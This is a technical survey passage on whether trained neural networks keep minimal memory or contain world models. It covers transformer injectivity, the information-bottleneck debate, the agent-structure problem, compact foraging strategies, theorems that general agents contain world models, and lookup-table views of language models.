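In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, a transformer language model gives every possible prompt its own final state. The final state is the list of numbers at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. If this holds, I(X;M) equals H(X), so the memory contains all the information in the prompt, and training never discards any of it.

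The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the network's parameters. If the network's components are smooth, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. This one is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different final states. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state. With a learning rate below 1, a step of gradient descent does not map a region with volume to a set without any, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps.

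The team also searched trained models for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same state. They found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then added each token in the vocabulary to ten prompts with very similar states, which gave 343 billion more pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time by finding the token that reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the state at every position, not only the last.

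This theorem rules out minimal memory for such models if minimal memory requires equivalent prompts to share exactly the same state. But the theorem also holds for untrained networks, so it cannot show what training tends to keep. It also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. A state of 4,000 16-bit numbers has at most 2^64,000 values, but 10,000 tokens from Llama-3.1's vocabulary of 128,255 can form about 2^170,000 prompts, so some long prompts must share a state in any actual computer. In natural language, hardly any two prompts are equivalent, because a later passage may quote an earlier one word for word. A perfect predictor would therefore have to remember nearly every word, so it too would give almost every prompt a different state.

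The result also fits with the merging that van Rossem and Saxe saw. In their basic model, the distance between two equivalent states shrinks exponentially. If it halves every 1,000 steps, it is about a millionth of its initial size after 20,000 steps. For all practical purposes the states have merged, yet at no finite time is the distance zero. (ReLU networks fall outside the theorem because ReLU has a kink, so in those an exact merger is possible.)

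A transformer is also under little pressure to compress. It keeps the internal states of all earlier tokens, and attention can read them at any later step, so the memory M must include them all. The architecture has no equivalent of the theorem's penalty on storage, except at the limit of its context window. A recurrent network with a small hidden state is a fairer test because it can store less.

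### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers have argued about whether networks discard irrelevant information since Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep learning works like an information bottleneck. In this framework, a good internal representation Z of an input X minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where Y is whatever the network has to predict and β sets how much prediction matters. When β is very large, the best Z keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y and, among such representations, holds the fewest bits. That is the theorem's order of priorities too, with performance first and minimality second.

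Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that training has a short fitting phase, in which the network gains information about the labels, and a much longer compression phase, in which it loses information about the input. Tishby and his colleagues held that this compression is why networks do well on new data. If compression had turned out to be a general feature of gradient descent, it could have replaced the theorem's simplicity condition.

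Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression came from the choice of units. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they found compression with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, but not with linear units or units that level off at only one end, such as ReLU.

The exact value of I(X;Z) is uninformative in a deterministic network, so both sides divided each unit's range into bins and treated values in the same bin as equal. The effect of this binning is easy to reproduce with bins of width 0.1 and one unit that receives w·x, where x is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability.

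| Unit | Weight w | Outputs | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.25 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 2 bits |
| tanh | 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, then almost exactly 1 | 0 bits |
| ReLU | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 bits |
| ReLU | 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, the tanh unit appears to lose all information about its input, while the ReLU unit appears to lose none. In exact arithmetic, all four cases hold 2 bits. The weight changes how closely the tanh outputs cluster. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) credits Goldfeld and colleagues with the diagnosis that binned estimates can track clustering rather than a loss of information in the network.

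Clustering is real, though. If the next step of the computation could not distinguish values less than 0.1 apart, the large-weight tanh unit would in fact transmit nothing. The dispute was about what resolution to assume, and the studies assumed different ones. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that for units with unbounded outputs, the bin size or noise has to grow with the activity of each layer.

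Later work has mostly found compression in some networks but not others. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information, the case that matters for minimal memory. *Information Bottleneck*, which avoided estimation by using low-precision networks, found compression in the output layer in every experiment, but in hidden layers only with some types of unit. Low information about the input does not guarantee success on new data. Yang and colleagues point to an encoder that memorises its training set but still looks compressed by the original measure.

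*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) has the cleanest recent measurements, because the networks' units output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information finite without binning. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on three image datasets and one artificial one, and compared the information in each layer at the end of training with its highest value. In most networks it had fallen by at least a quarter. Stronger weight decay often increased the fall, though less clearly on the pictures of digits and clothing than on the other two datasets. One network trained on handwritten digits ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in a hidden layer, or roughly one pattern per digit. That is close to minimal memory, since most pictures leave little doubt about the digit.

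Other networks in the same study behaved differently. In one trained on images of clothing, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it, until it apparently passed on everything it received. Compression was not consistently associated with better accuracy on new data. With 10,000 test images, the method is also reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. For larger layers, the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits regardless of the true value.

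In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) revived the original claim for large language models. They followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 through training. Its information about the input first rose and then slowly fell, and the model approached a line on which each bit about the preceding text provides one bit about the following text. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had difficulty compressing their input. Across six model families, models closer to the line scored higher on benchmarks.

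This is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that such models lose nothing, because Conklin and colleagues used a much coarser measure. They rescaled each internal state to length 1, softly assigned it to a set of random directions, and measured how much the result reveals about, in most cases, a single token and, in a few, a longer context of up to four tokens. A model can lose information by this measure even if every prompt still has its own exact state. The measure also does not compare histories with the same posterior, so a model on the line need not have minimal memory.

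### Excess information at a stated noise level

The minimality claim can be tested by assuming that later computation reads the memory through noise of a known size. Without such an assumption, smooth networks automatically fail the test, and every network passes if the bins are coarse enough.

One way to set the noise level is to add random noise to the memory and increase it until the network's performance drops by a small amount fixed in advance. Researchers can then measure the excess information at that level. This also deals with the problem of scale, because a network that doubles all its internal signals and halves the weights that read them tolerates twice as much noise, so the result stays the same.

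Suppose a network stores a relevant bit as 1 or −1 and an irrelevant coin toss as 0.02 or −0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The network misreads the relevant bit less than once in a million times, while an attempt to read the toss succeeds only 54 per cent of the time, so the memory is nearly minimal. If the network also stores the toss as 1 or −1, the toss is as readable as the relevant bit and the memory is not minimal. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how the network stores the toss.

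The test also needs different histories that have the same posterior, and a decoder that tries to tell them apart. If the decoder identifies a fair coin toss correctly 90 per cent of the time, the excess is at least 0.53 bits. A decoder's failure doesn't show that there is no excess, because a better decoder might succeed. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion in practice, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is present even when a probe fails to find it. A report of minimal memory therefore has to specify the decoder as well as the noise level.

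Most of the conflicting results come from tests that measure different properties of a memory. The following cases show this for a regulator whose task is unrelated to the toss.

| What the memory holds | Can a linear probe find the posterior? | Do outputs agree after equivalent histories? | Do equivalent histories share a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior alone | Yes, if the encoding is linear | Yes | Yes |
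| The posterior and an unused coin toss | Yes, if the encoding is linear | Yes | No |
| The posterior and a coin toss that affects outputs | Yes, if the encoding is linear | No | No |
| A raw record, with the posterior computed later | Often not | Yes | No |

The probes of Shai and colleagues and the estimates of Lambrechts and colleagues for relevant variables test whether the posterior is present in the network, and their results are compatible with every prompt having its own state. The compression test results are harder to reconcile with minimal memory, because the test detects differences that reach the outputs and does not depend on reading fine detail inside the network. Some of the failures may be near misses at the 1 per cent threshold, but the transformer trained on random walks failed for half of the equivalent pairs while passing the distinction test almost perfectly.

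The experiment with drifting variables came closest to the test described here, since the irrelevant information was known and the agents acted optimally, but it had no stated noise level. Adding noise to those agents' hidden states would show whether the 5 or more excess bits survive noise that still lets the agents find the treasure, or whether training had already made the differences encoding those bits too small for the network to use.

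## Arguments for internal models that use another condition or none

Trained networks often keep more than the posterior in memory, so an argument that requires minimal memory applies to them only approximately. Some other arguments for internal models replace that condition with a limit on program length or with success in increasingly large environments, and others assume only that the regulator regulates successfully. Not all of these arguments use the same definition of "model".

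### A limit on program length

The agent-structure problem is whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents (LessWrong, *Agent-Structure Problem*). Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sketches a way to make it precise. For Altair, agent structure has three parts: a world model that updates as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. A policy is anything that receives observations, updates an internal state and outputs actions, whether or not it has these parts.

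Altair's idea is to run every policy in a wide range of environments up to some time t and discard those that fall too far short of ideal performance. The environments have to vary, or a simple rule may be enough to perform well. In mazes without loops, for example, "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end.

A lookup table lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Filtering by performance does not remove lookup tables, because every policy that performs well has a table that behaves identically. Altair therefore also discards policies whose descriptions exceed a certain length. A program that computes its actions stays the same length however long it runs, but a table grows exponentially with time because the number of possible sequences does. With two possible observations and two possible actions, a table for up to t observations takes 2 + 4 + ... + 2ᵗ bits,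 which is about a million bits for 19 observations and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100.

No ten-line program will perform well in a wide range of environments, so Altair keeps the length limit at or above the length of an ideal agent. Altair hopes that only policies with agent structure will remain as the run time grows, performance approaches the ideal and the limit falls towards the ideal agent's length. Altair stresses that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms, including "degree of agent structure", still lack definitions. Altair would welcome a disproof as much as a proof.

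A counting argument might supply the missing step. Very few programs of a given length behave like an ideal agent, so if a program does and is barely longer than the ideal agent, it is probably a slightly altered copy of that agent. This argument is only a sketch, and it gets weaker as the program gets longer.

Altair's condition concerns description length, and the evidence on whether training favors short descriptions is mixed. Excluding complete tables requires no simplicity bias, because a network with a billion 16-bit parameters can store only 16 billion bits, and the binary table exceeds that at 33 observations. But the counting argument requires networks whose descriptions are close to the shortest possible, and training does not reliably produce those. For example, the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity had far longer descriptions than the compiled program. Descriptions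 that long have plenty of room for partial tables and for separate rules of thumb for common situations.

Even if a limit on program length worked, it would not ensure minimal memory, because a short program can store raw observations and compute the posterior later. Such a policy would still have a world model in Altair's sense, because it uses one to compute the posterior.

### Short strategies that are not Bayesian

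*A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) provides a small test of whether short, successful programs contain something like a posterior. It studies a foraging task in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. The study's reward rates imply that one port gives a reward 40 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. At each step, there is a 5 per cent chance that the ports swap rates.

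The optimal strategy uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a given port is the better one, and always picks the port more likely to be better. This requires unlimited precision. Ma and Hermundstad instead enumerated every distinct program with up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to try and which state to enter next, depending on whether there was a reward. The best program with two states is "win-stay, lose-go", which repeats a choice after a reward and switches otherwise.

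The Bayesian strategy earns a reward on 31.6 per cent of steps, the best five-state program on 30.4 per cent and random choice on 25 per cent. Win-stay, lose-go earns a reward on 27.8 per cent, which Ma and Hermundstad used as the threshold for a good program. They called a program structurally Bayesian if rounding the Bayesian probabilities to a few values could produce its states and transitions.

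| Maximum number of states | Programs | Good programs | Good programs that are structurally Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 26 (24%) |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 58 (1.4%) |

All these programs are short, since five states, each with one action and two successors, take about 28 bits to specify. Yet in almost all the good five-state programs, no ordering of the states resembles rising confidence in one port or the other. A program can therefore be short and do fairly well without containing even a coarse version of the posterior.

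Random choice earns 79 per cent of the Bayesian reward rate, so "fairly well" is an easy standard to meet here. Win-stay, lose-go closes 42 per cent of the gap between random and Bayesian play, and the best five-state program closes 82 per cent. Altair's filter would eventually discard all of these strategies.

The number of states is also a different measure from program length. The Bayesian update is a one-line formula, but computing it exactly requires infinitely many states, so a cap on states excludes the strategy that a cap on program length would favour. The cap in this study limits memory to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Wentworth's two-stage theorem does not cover a regulator with so little memory, because that regulator cannot act optimally.

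Bayesian and other programs differ less in behaviour than in structure. Ma and Hermundstad compared the choices of 4,492 programs, including the good ones and 262 weaker ones that link them by single changes. Another 1,452 programs were almost indistinguishable from the structurally Bayesian ones over sequences of ten choices. Changing one transition or one action in a good program tended to produce another good program. A search guided only by reward could therefore move from a Bayesian design to a different one without losing much reward along the way.

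### Success in ever larger environments

Altair also suggests using robustness to filter out tables. A finite table covers only the situations it lists, so it should fail in a larger class of environments. A version of this idea has a short proof for policies that are finite automata.

Let the environment grow in stages, each adding starting states and goals to the previous one. Performance at a stage is the sum of the policy's success probabilities over all combinations of goal and starting state. At every step, the policy reads a string that encodes the goal, the starting state and the history so far, and outputs one of finitely many actions. A lookup table has entries for finitely many of these strings and a default action for the rest.

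Suppose c combinations of goal and starting state appear in the entries. For every other combination, the table takes the default action at every step, just like the constant policy that always takes that action. Each combination adds at most 1 to the sum, so the table can outperform that constant policy by at most c, however large the environment becomes. A policy whose lead over every constant policy grows without limit therefore cannot be a lookup table.

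A finite automaton reads the string one symbol at a time, moves between states, and outputs the action attached to the state where it stops. If only one action followed infinitely many strings, the policy would be a table with that action as its default, so at least two actions must each follow infinitely many strings. Because the automaton has finitely many states, some of the strings that lead to each of these actions must bring it back to a state it has already visited. The automaton must therefore contain a cycle leading to each action. These can be the same cycle, as in an automaton that alternates between two states with different actions.

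These cycles are real internal structure, and a table lacks them. A table written as an automaton is a tree whose branches all end in the default action. Van Rossem and Saxe saw both shapes in their parity network, whose states first formed a tree and then merged into a finite diagram.

The structure is still far from a world model. An automaton that goes left when the last symbol is 0 and right when it is 1 has the required cycles. If the last observation always showed the way to the goal, this automaton would succeed in environments of any size, even though it stores no earlier observations and does not predict the effects of its actions. The proof shows only that the policy handles infinitely many inputs with a repeating pattern.

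The proof requires only a finite number of states, not a preference for short descriptions or minimal memory. But it assumes success in an infinite series of environments, which no finite test can confirm. Gradient descent would have to find a rule that keeps working far beyond the training data, and it doesn't always find one. For example, the network that Lan and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ miscounted on long strings.

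### Competence at goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make no assumption about an agent's length, memory or architecture. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates, with bounded error, of P(s′|s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

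The agent receives goals made of simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n such conditions, and a goal may also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If this holds for all goals up to depth n, the agent's choices determine estimates P̂ such that

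|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.092 if δ is 0.5. At a depth of 10,001, the error is at most 0.0092 even if δ is 0.5. The model can miss rare events. If P is 0.001 and the depth is 101, the limit on the error is more than four times P, even for an optimal agent.

Richens and colleagues extract the estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. If the agent begins with "left", it succeeds if s′ follows at most k times in the next 100 attempts. If it begins with "right", it succeeds if s′ follows more than k times. When the true probability is 0.3, s′ has a 46 per cent chance of following at most 29 times and a 55 per cent chance of following at most 30 times. An optimal agent therefore begins with right for every k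 up to 29 and with left from 30 onwards. From the switch at 30, the outsider can estimate the probability as 30/100 without inspecting the agent's internals.

Goals with more than one step are essential. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next state, even optimal behaviour gives no useful bound on any single transition probability. Long-horizon goals thus serve a similar purpose to the rich set of tasks in the two-stage theorem.

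They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, however much training data they had, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents' average shortfall stayed within 4 per cent.

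In the paper's title, "contain" means that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this, but they do not prove that the agent uses those probabilities to plan. Their theorem covers every architecture, including lookup tables. A table that listed a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, even though it never predicts anything and an outsider has to extract the model. They criticise the 1970 good regulator theorem because a policy that takes the same action in every state could pass as a model. Their own theorem avoids that problem, but it does not show that the model is a working part of the agent, which is what Altair is looking for.

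*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about which alternative is more likely.

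Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for a deterministic agent. Suppose again that P is 0.3. The agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success (0.3), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

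Cifuentes extends the result to partial observability and proves that it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an optimal agent can use its knowledge of the environment to choose the first action, then move at random until the attempts have taken place. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and points out that the goals refer to real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

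Such an agent needs to remember little more than that the first move has happened, because nothing it sees afterwards affects its actions. Yet every transition probability can be worked out from its fixed policy. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a competent network has learned how its environment works and stores that knowledge in its parameters. It does not support the claim that the network tracks the current state of its environment. Shai and colleagues found that kind of tracking in a transformer when they recovered posteriors from its activations.

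These proofs do not depend on gradient descent favoring simple functions. The agent may still need that bias to meet their assumptions, because it must do well on all the goals that the proofs use, including any that were absent from training. Sterkenburg and colleagues found no general theorem on whether a preference for simple functions leads to success on new goals.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

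Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that requires neither simplicity nor a wide range of goals. They model an agent and its environment as two coupled, deterministic state machines. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset R of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves R once it is there.

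The observer can then use R to interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues require these beliefs to change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. It may include others, since the agent can forget. They prove that this consistency is equivalent to R being closed, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as holding and updating beliefs, and as acting in ways that it believes will keep it successful.

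Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at readings of 21 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and temperatures from 19 to 25 count as good. One closed set pairs "on" with 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and "off" with 22 to 25. An observer can therefore say that a thermostat in the "on" state believes the temperature is between 19 and 21.

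A smaller closed set, which pairs "on" with only 21 and "off" with only 22, gives the same thermostat much more precise beliefs. Neither interpretation is the correct one. Virgo and colleagues hold that a model depends partly on the observer, but that the patterns in the system's behaviour that allow the interpretation are real.

Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, yet the theorem covers it because it regulates successfully. The theorem does not distinguish the doorstop from a detective whose model changes as she uses evidence to eliminate suspects one by one.

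The theorem also puts no limit on excess information. If the thermostat stored an irrelevant coin toss, the observer could assign the same belief to states that differ only in the toss. For the theorem to apply, training therefore just has to produce a successful regulator. But the theorem shows only that an observer could consistently describe the regulator as having beliefs, not that a probe would find a posterior inside the network.

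### Tables made of circuits

The blog post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) challenges the idea that capable systems must have agent structure. According to the post, a large language model is a huge collection of shallow circuits, or short computations, that share neurons and can pass results to one another. Another shallow process selects which circuits to use. Its author had expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be relentless optimisers, but found that they tended to try one strategy after another and seldom used details of a failed attempt to form a complicated new plan.

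If this is right, Altair's length limit excludes a table of observation sequences, which grows exponentially with time, but not a table of reusable circuits. The table of circuits avoids this growth because the same circuits can serve in many situations. A policy could then be compact enough to meet the limit without having a single world model or planning module.

The post includes a guess, labeled extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. A number near that limit would undermine the comparison with a table. At 16 bits per parameter, a quadrillion circuits would have only 0.016 bits each, so they could not be independent entries. Most would have to follow from shared structure, which a table lacks.

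Commenters mostly accepted the post's description but doubted its conclusions. The post treats written tokens as a bottleneck because each carries only around 10 bits from one step of reasoning to the next. Several replies pointed out that attention also gives a model access to its internal states at earlier positions, which hold far more information, although this information can only move to later layers. Others noted that shallow circuits can generalise, as in small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, and that simple steps can add up to reasoning very different in kind from any single step. The author conceded that long chains of thought complicate the post's account.

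*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a separate claim about behaviour alone, that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Rarity should therefore predict failure better for models than for people. The claim can be tested only if someone defines "sufficiently similar" beforehand. It also does not specify how a model works internally, since a model could succeed on familiar tasks by using a general world model or many separate rules.

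The lookup-table view does not contradict Richens and colleagues or Virgo and colleagues. If a collection of circuits achieves enough long-horizon goals, the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. If it regulates successfully, an observer can ascribe beliefs to it. The dispute is over whether a network has one model that it uses for many tasks or many fragments that each cover a few cases.

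One commenter suggested that gradient descent favours local rules because it adjusts each weight to improve performance on particular training examples. Evolution, by contrast, makes random changes and selects them by their value over a whole lifetime, so it can reward a general procedure that helps a little in many situations. The commenter called this an unpolished theory. If it is correct, training could favour many local rules even where one general procedure has a shorter description. Shaw and colleagues' parity transformers fit that pattern, but van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network, which learned a general rule for the same task, does not.
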